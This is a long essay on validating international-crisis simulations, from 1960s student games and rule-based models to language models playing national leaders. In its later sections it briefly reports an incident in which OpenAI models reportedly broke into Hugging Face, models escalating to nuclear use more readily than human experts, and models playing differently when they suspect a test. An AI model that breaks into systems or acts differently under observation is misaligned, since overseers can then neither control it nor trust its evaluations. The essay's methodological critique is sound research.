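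Free text gives the umpire much more to interpret than a menu choice does, so changing the format would also change the umpire's influence unless the experiment controlled for it. The program could turn each menu choice into a short written order, so that the umpire receives the same kind of text from every group. The accident rule should be off, and whoever decides whether a run counts as escalation should not know which group it came from.

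A history of fierce border disputes suggests a goal even to the group whose instructions state none, and "resolve the dispute on your terms" is only one of many possible goals. Adding a group ordered to settle the dispute without war would show whether the rate of escalation rises with any objective or only with a coercive one.

If nuclear use turned out to be equally common in all four groups, the model, the scenario and the umpire would again be the suspected causes. Whatever the result, the experiment could not test Panda and Reddie's explanation, because it uses only one model with one training history. Researchers could test that explanation by training one copy of an open-weight model further on writing about restraint and ending wars early, training another copy on the same amount of unrelated text, and having both play the same games.

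League and Dawson write that if the goal does prove to be the cause, the earlier studies measured "the harness, not the models". The results would then be less useful for describing the character of GPT-5.2, but they would still be relevant to governments, because a model in government use would have a harness too. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter Moscow. That request contains a goal, so the cells with goals are the realistic ones for this use.

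## Checking the players, whether students, computer rules or language models

Two players with the same goal, options and deadline can still act differently, so the players need a separate check. Hermann (1967), in *Validation problems in games and simulations*, noted that validation depends partly on whether people take part.

When the players are human, the simulation and its reference system both contain people, so nobody has to write an equation for pride or for misreading a telegram. But the researcher has to show that the players' pride and misreadings roughly resemble those of heads of government. When the players are programmed, anyone can read the assumptions, but nothing can happen that the programmer did not provide for.

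### Students in place of statesmen

Most INS players were students standing in for statesmen. In a period of 50 to 70 minutes, a student set a nation's budget, answered its allies and perhaps went to war, with no foreign ministry to supply the files and no general staff to object. Losing office or a city had no consequences for the player outside the simulation. *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (Hermann and Hermann, 1967) notes in a footnote that the "nations" in its runs were student decision makers cast as the leaders of 1914.

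Using students to play leaders is easiest to defend when a choice depends more on the player's position than on who the player is. A twenty-year-old student and a sixty-year-old leader face the same dilemma if they can buy arms only by cutting consumption. Using students is harder to defend when the decision is whether to risk nuclear war, because fear, experience and bureaucratic habits probably matter a great deal there.

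Charles Hermann started from two real crises, Korea, which led to war, and Cuba, which did not, and tested 26 hypotheses about such decisions in INS runs. He expected players to act more readily as a crisis became more severe, but the results were mixed. Players' perceptions of the situation mattered more. They acted when they thought the other side was hostile, and the balance of capabilities made little difference. They also felt that they had to do something, though they doubted it would work.

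That last finding could be true of many real cabinets. The finding about capabilities is more doubtful, because a player who sees an army only as a figure on a form may neglect it more easily than a defence minister would. Evidence from outside the simulation could have helped settle this, but Hermann's book contains few comparisons with other research.

Another approach was to change the players and see whether the results changed. Wayman Crow and John Raser of the Western Behavioral Sciences Institute in California produced a cross-cultural simulation study in 1964, and in 1965 Raser reviewed the literature on the personal characteristics of political decision-makers. In 1966 H. Seki reported on two pilot runs of an international simulation in Japan. If players from different countries behave alike under the same rules, that behaviour is less likely to be peculiar to Americans. But two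 runs can't establish much, because even if each had a 30% chance of ending in war, both would stay peaceful about half the time. And if the players in both countries are young and in no real danger, agreement between them doesn't show that either group resembles a government.

The evidence is mixed on whether experienced officials are better surrogates, though they would seem to be. Those in Alker and Brunner's comparison ended up in a nuclear war, whereas the players at Dedham kept avoiding a showdown. The designs differed too much for either case to show how experience affects a player, but the contrasting results are a reason not to assume that it makes players either more or less cautious.

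### Governments made of rules

In SIPER, Bremer's version of the INS without players, each government pursues political stability, economic growth and national security. It sets a target for each of the first two based on its previous target, how far it met that target, and how well the nation closest to it in resources is doing. Governments raise a target after success more readily than they lower it after failure. Bremer took this idea from a theory of how business firms behave.

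A government also has to guess what others will do, and Bremer wrote five forecasting rules for this. Suppose a rival's force over the last four periods was 1,000, 1,100, 1,300 and 1,600 units, and the government remembers all four.

| Rule | How it forecasts the next period | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The present figure continues | 1,600 |
| 3 | The last change happens again | 1,900 |
| 2 | The average of the remembered figures | 1,250 |
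| 1 | A straight trend line through the remembered figures | 1,750 |
| 0 | Whichever of the other rules would have worked best last time | 1,900 |

Rule 0 looks back one period to see which rule would have forecast best. Rule 3 would have forecast 1,500 from the first three figures, closer to the actual 1,600 than any other rule, so the government uses Rule 3 again. Each rule reflects a view of the world. Averaging makes sense if a government thinks its surroundings are stable and its information unreliable, while projecting the last change forward makes sense if it trusts its information and expects change.

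These forecasts affect decisions on defence. Every nation in SIPER belongs to one of two alliances, each with a leader. The leader adds up the forces it expects the opposing alliance to have and assumes that the enemy intends to use all of them. If its own alliance will be stronger, the leader keeps its defence target unchanged. If not, it works out how much more force the alliance needs and suggests a share to each member.

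The members are less pessimistic. A member gives more weight to the forces of nations whose statements have been hostile, and arrives at its own figure. If the leader's figure is no higher, the member accepts it. If it is higher, they compromise:

defence share = own figure + (leader's figure − own figure) × (economic power + ideological power) / 2

Economic power is the share of the member's incoming trade and aid that comes from the leader. Ideological power depends on how similar the two political systems are and how polarised the world is. Both range from 0 to 1. If a member wants to spend 4% of its resources on defence, the leader suggests 8%, and the leader's economic and ideological power are 0.6 and 0.4, the member settles on 6%.

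A great advantage of computer rules is that a reader can trace a result to its cause. Bremer lists arms races among SIPER's emergent properties, meaning that no rule directly requires them. But the leaders' rule does much to produce them. A leader who does not expect to be stronger than the other wants more arms. If both leaders forecast in the same way, they cannot both expect to be stronger, so at least one always wants more. Someone who thinks real leaders will settle for rough parity can change that rule and run the model again.

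Bremer had too little information to compare costs and benefits properly, but his experience suggested that an all-computer model costs more to develop than a human-machine simulation, and that a mature one costs less and shows the effect of any change quickly. He invented 24 worlds of five nations each, and these nations behaved like real ones more often than those in the INS had.

He gave up everything that players do without a rule. SIPER has no non-aligned nations. Its governments exchange quantities of hostility, but no foreign minister can persuade another, and nobody can invent a compromise that isn't already in the program. The surrogate problem also remains, because the rules are one scholar's idea of how statesmen decide.

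Explicit computer rules can still rest on guesses. Benson's "Simple Diplomatic Game" gave each state an index of aggressiveness built from nine indicators, and a state with a low score responded less forcefully. According to Krend, there was no theory of how much each indicator should count, so Benson set the weights by intuition. While rebuilding the game, Krend also began to suspect that builders lose control over what they are simulating as they add more theory to a model.

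### Machine players before language models

By the 1980s, researchers had begun to write foreign-policy programs that worked with symbols and statements as well as numbers. RAND built prototype models of superpower leaderships for use in political-military simulations. Mallery (1994), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, reviewed the published systems of this kind. He had first presented the work at a conference in 1988.

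Mallery understood that artificial intelligence was attractive because it might help officials interpret more information than they had time to consider. He thought the research systems were promising but not ready for practical decisions, and he concluded that using the technology in critical areas of national defence was "ill-advised". In the meantime he wanted computers to index, file and retrieve documents while people did the thinking. Panda and Reddie's list of suitable jobs for language models, written nearly four decades later, has much in common with his.

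He also wanted criteria for evaluating such models, and listed problems that included "data poverty", "inferential poverty" and equifinality, where different processes lead to the same outcome. Language models have eased the first two. A program of the 1980s contained little beyond what somebody had coded into it, whereas a language model is trained on more diplomatic history than any minister could read. But equifinality is now a greater difficulty. If a language model recommends a blockade, as Kennedy chose in 1962, nobody can tell from the recommendation whether the model weighed the risks or reproduced Kennedy's decision from its training data.

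### Experts and models in the same crisis

The most direct way to check a surrogate is to have it play alongside the people it stands for. Max Lamparth, a co-author of the study of inconsistent free-form answers, did something close to this with colleagues in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and had language models simulate the same teams' decisions. The models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so the exact differences are now out of date.

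The experts and the models responded similarly at a high level but differed in individual actions. The models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on changes in the scenario. Payne stresses these differences, describing the models as significantly more aggressive than the people and highly susceptible to framing.

The result also depended on whether the researchers asked the model to decide for the team directly or had it write out a discussion among the players first. The simulated discussions were poor and kept up what the paper calls a "farcical harmony". This matters for any claim about governments, because real advisers quarrel. An air force chief who wants to bomb and a diplomat who wants to wait may push a president towards an option that neither proposed. A model that writes both parts in the same agreeable voice leaves that process out, even if its final answer matches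 a human team's.

Broad agreement with experts is better evidence than most crisis simulations have had, early or recent, but it doesn't show that newer models would agree too, or that the agreement would hold in different crises. Payne's tournament tested much newer models, but no people played it, so there is no human rate to compare with his figure of 95%. The rules would be the most likely cause of that high rate if experienced officials playing under them also used tactical nuclear weapons in most games, and the models would be if the officials hardly ever did.

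### Characters on request

A researcher can tell a language model to play anyone by giving it a role prompt, such as "you are the cautious prime minister of a small island state". Role prompts seem to solve the surrogate problem, since a one-sentence instruction could not turn a student into an ageing general.

Lamparth and colleagues gave the simulated players different characteristics, up to extremes such as "pacifist" and "aggressive sociopath", and found no significant difference in the responses. A human team of pacifists would presumably play differently from a team of sociopaths. If the character in the prompt has so little effect on the choices, a model that plays both "Xi Jinping" and "the American president" may not be simulating two distinct leaders.

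An older program, Crisiscom, handled character more openly. Ithiel de Sola Pool and Allan Kessler described it in 1965. It simulated how a leader filters information. Each simulated leader gave more attention to messages that fitted his existing interpretation, set others aside and forgot some. Pool and Kessler fed identical messages about the week before the First World War to a simulated kaiser and a simulated tsar. By the end of the week, the two were attending to different events and had different views of how the people involved felt about one another. The differences looked plausible to people who knew the history. This is modest evidence, but it shows that changing the leader changed the result, and a reader could find out why.

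Newer models may follow role prompts better. On the first turn of Payne's games, models wrote about an "unpredictable" reputation that they probably took from the briefing, but this is evidence only of an effect on what they wrote. A model can call itself a madman and still take the same actions it would have taken without that role. Before attributing anything to a leader's personality, a researcher should run the same model through the same crisis many times under opposite characters and compare how often it takes each action. This is especially important when one model plays all eight nations, as in the design by Rivera and colleagues.

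The developer's training also gives a model something like a character that the experimenter did not choose. Payne asks whether training on people's ratings of answers leaves models with strategic blind spots. If GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline because it was trained to be a harmless assistant, its restraint is not evidence about the caution of statesmen. Khrushchev backed down for other reasons, and a developer could remove the model's restraint in the next version.

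A study of AI advisers should use models trained to show restraint, because a real adviser would have that training too. Elbaum and Panter used a lightly trained model, which gave them a hard test but makes their games a weaker guide to the models a defence ministry would probably buy.

### Fluent reasoning and face validity

Payne's models produced 780,000 words of reasoning, which he notes is more than *War and Peace* and the *Iliad* combined, and about three times the 260,000 words recorded over 43 hours of deliberations by Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. Much of the text reads well. In one passage, a model considers whether its rival's mismatched signals come from deception or poor impulse control, and decides to assume deception.

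A reader who is impressed by this is judging face validity, or how realistic the simulation looks. It is the easiest of Hermann's criteria to apply, and it can mislead in both directions. Many of Bloomfield's players became absorbed in their game, but players can also become absorbed in a game that misrepresents politics. A feature that looks absurd, such as reducing a whole economy to one number, may still do the same job in the simulation as the real thing does in the world.

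Enthusiasm is also a poor measure of what people learn. When James Robinson and colleagues compared a weekly simulation with case studies in three undergraduate courses, the simulation group had better attendance, but the two groups showed no direct difference in how well they mastered facts or principles.

Fluency is especially weak evidence when the player is a language model, because its developers trained it to produce text that resembles human writing. Suppose that a model whose decisions resemble a leader's writes convincing memos 95% of the time, and that a model whose decisions do not still writes them 90% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely should, after reading a convincing memo, raise the probability that the model decides like a leader only to about 51%. Nobody had trained SIPER's equations to sound like a foreign ministry, so the believable arms race they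 produced was slightly stronger evidence.

The design of Payne's experiment also contributes. His procedure requires the strategic assessments that he says the models produced "unprompted". The model must begin every turn with an assessment and forecast of the opponent, and must also explain any gap between its forecast and its action. The content of the answers is the model's own, and some of it may be insightful, but the model reasons about the opponent's mind because the procedure requires it.

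Payne says the procedure allows researchers to study whether the stated reasons inform the decisions or "merely accompany them". A researcher could test this by stopping the game after the model's assessment, replacing the assessment with an equally fluent one that reaches the opposite conclusion about the opponent, and then asking for the action. If the action stays the same, the assessment probably only accompanied the decision. If the action changes, the text has at least some influence, though this would not show that a president reasons the same way.

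Hermann and colleagues considered plausibility necessary for a valid forecast but not sufficient, at least where policy depends on the forecast. They advised researchers to consult policy planners, who have working expectations about how things usually turn out. They also quoted a warning from the psychologists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that hypotheses are seldom plausible when they are new. A panel of experts may therefore reject a simulation because it is wrong or because it revealed something they did not know.

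Testing a model beyond its normal range is a quick way to supplement expert opinion. Hermann and colleagues gave the example of an education planners' theory in which college enrolment grew exponentially. The theory fitted the data very well until about 1950, but it implied that by 2050 American colleges would have more students than the United States had people. Crisis simulations can be tested in the same way with little effort. A researcher could replace the disputed province with a disputed fishing licence, leave the rest of the instructions unchanged and run the game again. If the two nuclear powers still exchange strikes, the simulation is probably not valid, however well the players explain their decisions.

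Such checks are less common than they should be. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg, reviews studies that use language models as the actors in social simulations. Many of these studies relied solely on subjective judgments of whether the behaviour was believable. Even the most rigorous validation did not adequately show that the simulations were accurate enough for their purpose. The review also found little awareness of the older debates about simulation. It covers social simulation in general, so it doesn't give a failure rate for crisis studies, but researchers there face the same temptation to accept believable behaviour as validation when the actors write well.

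### Cohen's objections and calibration against people

Some critics think language models are unsuitable as players, however thoroughly they are checked. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play a matrix wargame as an expert does. In a matrix game, players propose actions and argue for what those actions would achieve. Cohen, like Panda and Reddie, starts from the premise that professional wargames exist to study human decisions. On that premise, it makes little sense to use language models as players unless a government plans to let them make its strategic decisions.

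Cohen then lists ways the models differ from people. The models pursue their assigned goals, while people treat a wargame as a test of survival. They hold no grudge against the facilitator and have no favourites among the other players. People forget things, in patterns nobody understands well, and even the best-informed official knows far less than a model has read. Cohen also cites the incident in which OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and asks how anyone could trust such a player to follow the rules or keep a secret.

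The break-in is a good reason to keep models away from live systems and to watch for cheating where a game keeps score. It is weaker evidence about whether a model that can only pick from a menu of diplomatic moves would choose as a minister does. The point about survival applies to human players too, since officials in an exercise know that their lives are not at risk.

A designer can try to build in forgetting, as Payne did by making his models' memory of earlier turns fade. That doesn't ensure that the models forget the right things, and Cohen is right that nobody has a good account of what officials forget. The missing grudges may be harder to add. A prompt can tell a model to resent someone, but Lamparth and colleagues' results with simulated pacifists and sociopaths suggest that the instruction may have little effect.

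Cohen's most basic objection is that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how odd people are. This is a higher standard than the older researchers set for any surrogate. Students could be useful without being as odd as Khrushchev, as long as they responded to some of the same things in a similar way. Whether a model does so is an empirical question, which Cohen prejudges by saying "ever".

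Payne's answer in principle is to calibrate the models against known patterns of human reasoning. This would mean comparing a model's behaviour with people's, correcting the differences and then checking that the correction works on new cases. Suppose 60 experts play a crisis and 6 of them threaten to use nuclear weapons, while the model does so in half of its runs. A researcher could reword the instructions until the model's rate also fell to 10%, but this would only show that some instructions produce that rate. To test the correction, the researcher would need to keep the same instructions and compare the model with different people in a second crisis.

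The human rate is also uncertain. With 6 threats from 60 experts, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is about 5% to 20%, so a model that makes threats 18% of the time might be as well calibrated as one that makes them 10% of the time. Experts are expensive and busy, which is one reason to want machine players.

Researchers should also compare the whole spread of choices, not just the average, and how those choices change with the situation. If half of the experts would withdraw and half would attack, a model that always chose a blockade might have the same average severity but resemble none of them. In Hermann's experiments, players responded to perceived hostility and hardly at all to capabilities, so an experimenter could start by varying the two separately, for people and for models. If doubling the rival's missiles changed the models' choices but not the people's, the models would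 be poor surrogates even if their overall rate of escalation matched.

Published findings are a risky standard for judging whether language models play as people do. Payne looks for patterns that scholars have already described, such as the misperceptions that Robert Jervis documented in 1976. The models were very probably trained on Jervis's work or on the many texts that discuss it. When a model misreads a rival in the way Jervis describes, it may be making the mistake as a person would, or it may be writing a scene in which leaders make it. Comparing the models with people in new experiments, whose results are not in any training data, would distinguish the two.

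Even a well-calibrated model is limited by the people used to calibrate it. If a model perfectly matched the experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study, it would represent national security experts in a fictional crisis. Researchers would still have to infer from those experts how a president would act with real missiles on the way. The builders of the INS faced the same problem with their students, and running the model more times would not reduce it.

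## Replaying past crises and forecasting new ones

One way to avoid the surrogate problem is to compare a simulation with what real leaders did. To test event validity in this way, the experimenter sets up the simulation to match the start of a past crisis, lets it run, and checks whether it ends as the crisis did. Wargame designers still use the idea. An article in Small Wars Journal suggests replaying a historical battle or forecasting one before it takes place. Its example compares how well one can model the Battle of Kharkov in the Second World War and the 2022 battle for the same city.

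### The July crisis with student players

In the summer of 1961, at Northwestern, Hermann and Hermann ran the INS twice, modeling it on Europe in July 1914. The five nations stood for Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain, but the players were not supposed to know that. They received disguised versions of an international history, statements of their nation's domestic and foreign policies, and real diplomatic messages from the crisis. The researchers relied on Robert North's group at Stanford for the documents. The group's chronology ran from 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, to 6 August, when most of Europe was at war.

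Hermann and Hermann had to choose the roles carefully because the people with the titles did not always make the decisions. In July 1914 the French president, the premier (who was also foreign minister) and the political director of the foreign ministry were all away on a mission to Russia. The minister of justice stood in as foreign minister, but he was a novice in foreign affairs and relied heavily on an official named Philippe Berthelot, so Berthelot became one of the roles. For Austria-Hungary, they passed over Emperor Franz Joseph, who was old, recovering from a serious illness, and less influential than some of his officials. They chose Conrad, the chief of the general staff, because more material was available about him than about any other key figure there. A language-model study in which a single agent plays "France" leaves out the question of who was running the foreign ministry.

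The researchers then looked for students who resembled these men. They coded each leader's personality traits from a small sample of texts, using categories from standard tests such as the California Psychological Inventory. This was the weakest step, because nobody checked whether a second coder would have found the same traits in the same texts. If one coder finds Conrad domineering and another finds him anxious, the student playing him matches only one coder's opinion of Conrad. Hermann and Hermann said that readers should treat the traits only as "tentative approximations". They checked the coding of the players' messages during the runs more carefully. Coders who rated those messages for hostility and for statements about capability reached reliabilities of .82 and .83, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

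After the runs, a questionnaire asked players how closely the simulation resembled various historical situations. Players mentioned the First World War, but most ticked several events, so Hermann and Hermann could not tell how much more the runs resembled 1914 than, for example, Hitler's ultimatum to Poland. They thought an open question, without a list, might have produced fewer mentions of 1914. They had also failed to ask when players first noticed the likeness, which mattered because a messenger had apparently suggested the parallel to several people near the end of one run.

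The messengers, who carried notes between the nations, filled in the same questionnaire, and six of the nine reported a similarity to the First World War. Hermann and Hermann suspected that carrying everyone's messages gave the messengers an overall view that the players lacked. Language-model players often have a similar view. In Rivera and colleagues' game, every agent reads a description of all eight nations and a running history of events, which makes a familiar pattern much easier to spot.

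Some of what happened in 1914 could not have happened in the simulation. The INS has no geography, and the disguised messages contained no explicit geographical statements. Germany's war plan depended largely on geography, since it called for an attack on France through Belgium before Russia could finish mobilising. Players drew maps of their simulated world, and the researchers measured how far apart allies and enemies appeared on them, but the results were too ambiguous to report in the article. The INS also divides time into long periods, each with a budget, which poorly suits the pace of the 1914 crisis. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it, and ordered it again on the 30th. On the 31st Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising.

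No one played Serbia either, although Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia started the war. Leaving Serbia out could also affect the historical comparison. One of the article's tests used data that Dina Zinnes had collected on hostility in 1914. When Zinnes ran a similar test that included Serbia alongside the five great powers, the result was no longer significant. With so few nations, adding one can make a statistical pattern disappear, so matching the five-nation pattern may be weak evidence that a simulation is valid.

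Hermann and Hermann had doubts about publishing the study, but did so because copies of the Navy's report had run out, nobody had conducted a more complete set of historical runs, and other writers were already discussing these two. They presented the work mainly as an examination of a way to evaluate simulations and warned against reading it as a direct validation of the INS. That description is fair, since the study shows in detail how to set up a historical replay and its footnotes are an excellent list of what can go wrong. In 1974 Brewer still included reconstructions of past events among the directions that gaming research should take.

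### Ten runs of a war that might not have happened

Even with all these faults repaired, a simulation that produced a general war every time would be wrong if the war had only a 30% chance of happening. Verba and Thorson's objection to prizing low variance therefore applies here too. Verba (1964) discussed the Hermanns' early report on the runs in *Simulation, Reality, and Theory in International Relations*.

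Imagine three simulations of July 1914, each run ten times.

| Simulation | Runs that end in war | Runs that match history | Error if the true chance was 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 70 points |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 points |
| C | 0 | 0 | 30 points |

A matches history perfectly, while C, which never produces the war, doesn't match it at all. But B matches the war's true chance perfectly, and C comes closer to that chance than A does.

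Nobody knows the true chance of war, and a single outcome isn't enough to determine it. The outbreak of war rules out little besides a chance of zero, though it makes higher chances more plausible than lower ones. Someone who thought the chance was equally likely to be 30% or 100% should, on learning that war broke out, raise the probability of 100% from 50% to about 77% (1 divided by 1.3). Even this modest shift assumes that the researcher would also have replayed the crisis if it had ended peacefully. But people replay July 1914 because it ended in war, and a simulation that always produces war can't fail on a crisis chosen for that reason.

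A better test would include crises that looked dangerous but passed without war, such as the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 or the Agadir crisis of 1911. The share of runs that end in war then serves as the simulation's probability of war for each crisis. The researcher can score these probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 for war, 0 for peace), where lower is better. If three of ten crises ended in war, a simulation that always produces war scores .70, and one that never does scores .30. One that produces war in 30% of its runs for every crisis scores .21, although it can't tell a dangerous crisis from a harmless one. A simulation that produces war in 80% of runs for the three real wars and in 10% for the others scores about .02. That result would be impressive, and replaying a single crisis could not demonstrate it.

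The number of runs also matters. A perfect simulation of a crisis with a 30% chance of war would produce exactly three wars in ten runs only about 27% of the time, though it would produce between one and five wars about 92% of the time. With two runs, as in 1961, it would produce no war 49% of the time, one war 42% of the time and two wars 9% of the time. No result of the Hermanns' two runs could therefore have been strong evidence for or against the INS.

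A researcher also has to decide how closely a simulation must match events. Many different chains of events would fit the description "a war between two alliances", but far fewer would fit "Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia on 28 July, Russia mobilises, Germany issues an ultimatum". A simulation with a 90% chance of getting each of ten successive decisions right would reproduce the whole chain only about 35% of the time, so requiring the exact sequence would usually mean rejecting a rather good model of the decision-makers.

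Researchers can get around this by replaying the crisis one step at a time. The player for Russia receives the true record up to the morning of 29 July and chooses what to do. The researcher then restores the true record, whatever the player chose, and asks for the next decision. A single crisis yields dozens of comparisons, although they are not independent, since the same few people made all the decisions. The method also cannot detect errors that build up from step to step. Hermann and colleagues discussed a similar limit on testing a theory in parts. When the parts of a system affect each other only weakly, one can treat them separately over short periods, but over longer periods their interactions dominate.

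Even a simulation that closely matches a past crisis might do so for the wrong reason. Hermann and colleagues warned about "overdetermined" events, which have several sufficient causes present at once. If the alliances, the arms race and the mobilisation plans could each have produced a war in 1914, a simulation containing only one of them would still end in war and would look valid. Historians can't settle which causes mattered, so a simulation can be tested against the outcome in August 1914 but not against an agreed explanation. According to a discussion of the war's origins on H-Diplo, a scholarly network for diplomatic history, disinterested scholars still disagree more than a century later, and we cannot tell leaders what they should have done to avoid the war.

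### Players who have read the history

In 1961 the disguise had to keep students from recognizing the July crisis from what they remembered from school. Language models' training data includes textbooks, memoirs, published diplomatic documents and a century of historians' arguments about the crisis. A model that takes the disguised Austria-Hungary to war may have assessed the situation as Conrad did, or it may be reproducing the history in its training data.

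In 2023 Wenyue Hua and colleagues built WarAgent, in which language-model agents play the countries in the First World War, the Second World War and the Warring States period of ancient China. They replaced the countries' names with neutral labels. They also varied the event that sets off the crisis, to explore whether history could have taken another course. The models, from the GPT-4 generation, are long out of date, but the design descends directly from the Hermanns' and has the same weakness in a worse form. Even without names, a model trained on accounts of the First World War can recognise it from the murder of an empire's heir by a nationalist from a small neighbouring country, followed by the empire's ultimatum.

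It helps to write down how recognition affects the result. Let r be the share of runs in which the model recognises the crisis, w the rate of war in those runs, and q the rate of war in the others. The rate that the experimenter observes is

r × w + (1 − r) × q

Suppose the model recognises 1914 in 80% of runs and then always follows the historical script, but goes to war in only 10% of the runs where it doesn't recognise the crisis. The observed rate of war is 82%, which an experimenter might report as strong event validity. Recognition could also lower the rate, if the model associates 1914 with catastrophe and avoids war whenever it recognises the crisis. If it still recognises 1914 in 80% of runs and goes to war in half of the others, the observed rate is 10%. Without measuring recognition, the experimenter can't tell even the direction of the error.

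An experimenter can adapt the Hermanns' questionnaire to measure whether a model recognizes the disguised crisis, by giving the briefing to a separate copy that will not play and asking which historical events it resembles. Asking the player itself could give it the idea, as the messenger did. The Hermanns' players ticked several events, which shows why the test needs a control. If the model names July 1914 for 90% of the disguised briefings, but also for 60% of invented crises with two alliances and an ultimatum, then July 1914 is partly its stock answer to that kind of question.

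Another useful test would compare the model's choices on versions of the briefing that it often identifies with its choices on versions that it rarely identifies. If the choices are the same, recognition probably matters little. This is not conclusive, because a model may follow a pattern from its training data without being able to name the source. Evidence from renaming alone is hard to interpret. The colour names that Shrivastava and colleagues tried made little difference, which could mean that the real names never mattered or that the models still recognised what the colour names stood for.

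The experimenter should also ask the separate copy whether the briefing looks like a test, because a model that suspects it is being tested may play differently whether or not it recognises 1914.

### Altered facts, invented crises and recent ones

Changing an important fact is a stronger remedy for recitation than changing names. In a disguised 1914, the experimenter could have Britain's counterpart announce in the first week that it will fight, or remove the alliance between the counterparts of France and Russia. A model reciting the history will tend to reach the same war by the same steps, while one responding to the situation should at least change its reasoning, and probably some of its choices. WarAgent applies this principle when it varies the trigger.

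However, nobody knows how the altered crisis would have ended, so event validity no longer applies. Experts could predict beforehand which way a change should push the result, but the disagreement on H-Diplo suggests that they would often contradict one another. Some changes are less open to dispute. Few historians would expect war to become more likely if the assassin had missed, so a simulation result showing that it did would need an explanation.

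A model can't remember how an invented crisis ended, because nobody has written a history of Alpha, Beta and their oranium. But it can still recognise the type of crisis. A border province, an ultimatum and a nervous ally appear in hundreds of novels and case studies, and in most of them something dramatic happens, since a crisis that fizzles out is dull to read about. An invented crisis also has no real outcome, so the model's simulation can only be compared with how people play the same crisis, which again raises the question of whom those people represent.

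A simulation of a recent crisis can still be compared with the real outcome. If the crisis began and ended after the last date in the model's training data, that data can't include how it turned out. The experimenter has to verify the date and cut off the model's internet access. Few crises qualify, though, and the count returns to zero with each new model. By the time there are enough to test a model, its developer will probably have replaced it.

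A less obvious leak comes from the person who writes the briefing. Someone who knows that a crisis ended in a ceasefire will tend to mention the mediator who arranged it and leave out the four others who failed. A model might then find the right outcome because the briefing points to it. The Stanford chronology had the same problem in 1961. According to its title, it covered events "preceding the outbreak" of the war, so the events were selected with the war in mind. Payne's tournament had a milder version of the problem, because one scenario included a warning to players that their opportunity might not return.

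One could also train a model only on texts written before July 1914. These would cover the alliances and earlier crises but not the outcome of the July crisis, and the model might learn something of how people at the time thought about honour and mobilisation. But it would have far less training data, and might play worse simply because it was weaker. The texts would also lack the secret papers that governments published only after the war, so the experimenter would have to supply those, with the same risk of hindsight.

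For most purposes, recent crises seem the best of these choices, with altered versions of older ones as a check on whether the model responds to the facts. In principle, the problem of hindsight is simple to solve by writing the briefing before the crisis is over, which turns the replay into a forecast.

### What a correct forecast supports

Forecasting is an appealing test because the answer isn't yet available to the model or the experimenter. Hermann and colleagues thought it valuable but much more complicated than it appears. In their simplest example, Carl correctly predicts the result of this week's football match. We have learned something about that match, but whether to trust him next week depends on how he made the prediction. A lucky guess gives us no reason to trust him, but if he relied on something both matches have in common, his success may be a good reason to.

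This is why they wanted forecasts to come from an explicit theory. Without one, a confirmed forecast is weak support for the next. Three of their reasons bear on simulations:

- The success may be a coincidence, or the event may have had several sufficient causes. Repeated forecasts would expose most such cases.
- The forecast may rest on a spurious correlation, which can survive many repetitions. To find it, a researcher has to change one component, hold the others constant and see whether the forecast changes.
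- A source may work well within certain limits and fail badly outside them. Without knowing its parts, nobody can say where the limits are.

Bremer's SIPER would meet this requirement. A simulation with language models as players meets it only in part, because the experimenter can change the scenario but not individual assumptions within the models.

The requirement for an explicit theory may be too strict for events that happen often. If an opaque forecaster has done well on 500 questions about elections and ceasefires, it is reasonable to expect it to do well on the next 50 of the same kind, even if no one understands how it works. Nuclear crises are too rare to provide such a track record, so trust in a forecast about them has to rest on the explicit theory behind it.

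A theory is easier to test if its forecasts are definite rather than probabilistic. Hermann and colleagues imagined a theory in which the strongest nation always attacks the second strongest if, and only if, the latter's growth will put it ahead within five years. A single peaceful overtaking would refute this theory, but not one that says only that such an attack becomes more likely. Definite forecasts can be dangerous to act on, however, because the theory does not describe what happens when they fail. Hermann and colleagues gave the example of a theory that forecasts the accumulation of capital in a poor country, where the actual result is a revolution.

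They also considered a theory that gives a 75% chance of war under certain conditions. If those conditions occur and there is no war, the outcome neither refutes the theory, which allowed a 25% chance of peace, nor supports it. Testing the theory would require a series of such cases to see whether war followed in about three quarters of them, as one checks a weather forecaster who often says "75% chance of rain". Distinguishing a true rate of 75% from one of 50% takes about 29 cases, given an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If suitable crises arose once every two years, the test would take nearly 60 years.

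An accurate simulation can also look inaccurate if people believe its forecasts and act on them. Suppose a simulation correctly gives a 75% chance of war in each of twenty crises. Officials read its forecasts in ten of them and prevent half of the wars that would have followed. We should then expect 7.5 wars in the crises where nobody read the forecast and 3.75 in the others, a combined rate of 56% instead of 75%. A researcher could keep a random half of the forecasts sealed and score only those. This works well for forecasts of tariffs and cabinet reshuffles, but it is hard to imagine anyone agreeing to seal a credible warning of nuclear war.

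### Predicting an event and playing it out

Suppose an AI system answers several hundred questions about future real-world events roughly as accurately as professional forecasters do. Memory can't explain this result, because the events had not happened when the system answered. The result would be strong evidence that the system can forecast, but it would not validate crisis simulations, because it tests direct prediction and not role-play.

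To estimate the chance of a ceasefire by 31 August, a system can look up how long similar talks have taken, read the latest news and adjust its estimate. In a simulation, the model has to make decisions in a role, such as prime minister of one side, with a goal and a menu of options, and its choices shape the next round. A model could be excellent at forecasting but poor at making these decisions.

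Researchers could easily compare a model's crisis simulations with its direct forecasts. They would collect a few hundred questions about real, ongoing disputes that will be answered within weeks, such as whether a government will recall its ambassador, extend a truce or announce sanctions. For each question, they would ask the model directly for a probability, then have the same model play the leaders involved 200 times and use the share of runs in which the event occurs as a second forecast. Once the outcomes are known, they would compute a Brier score for each method.

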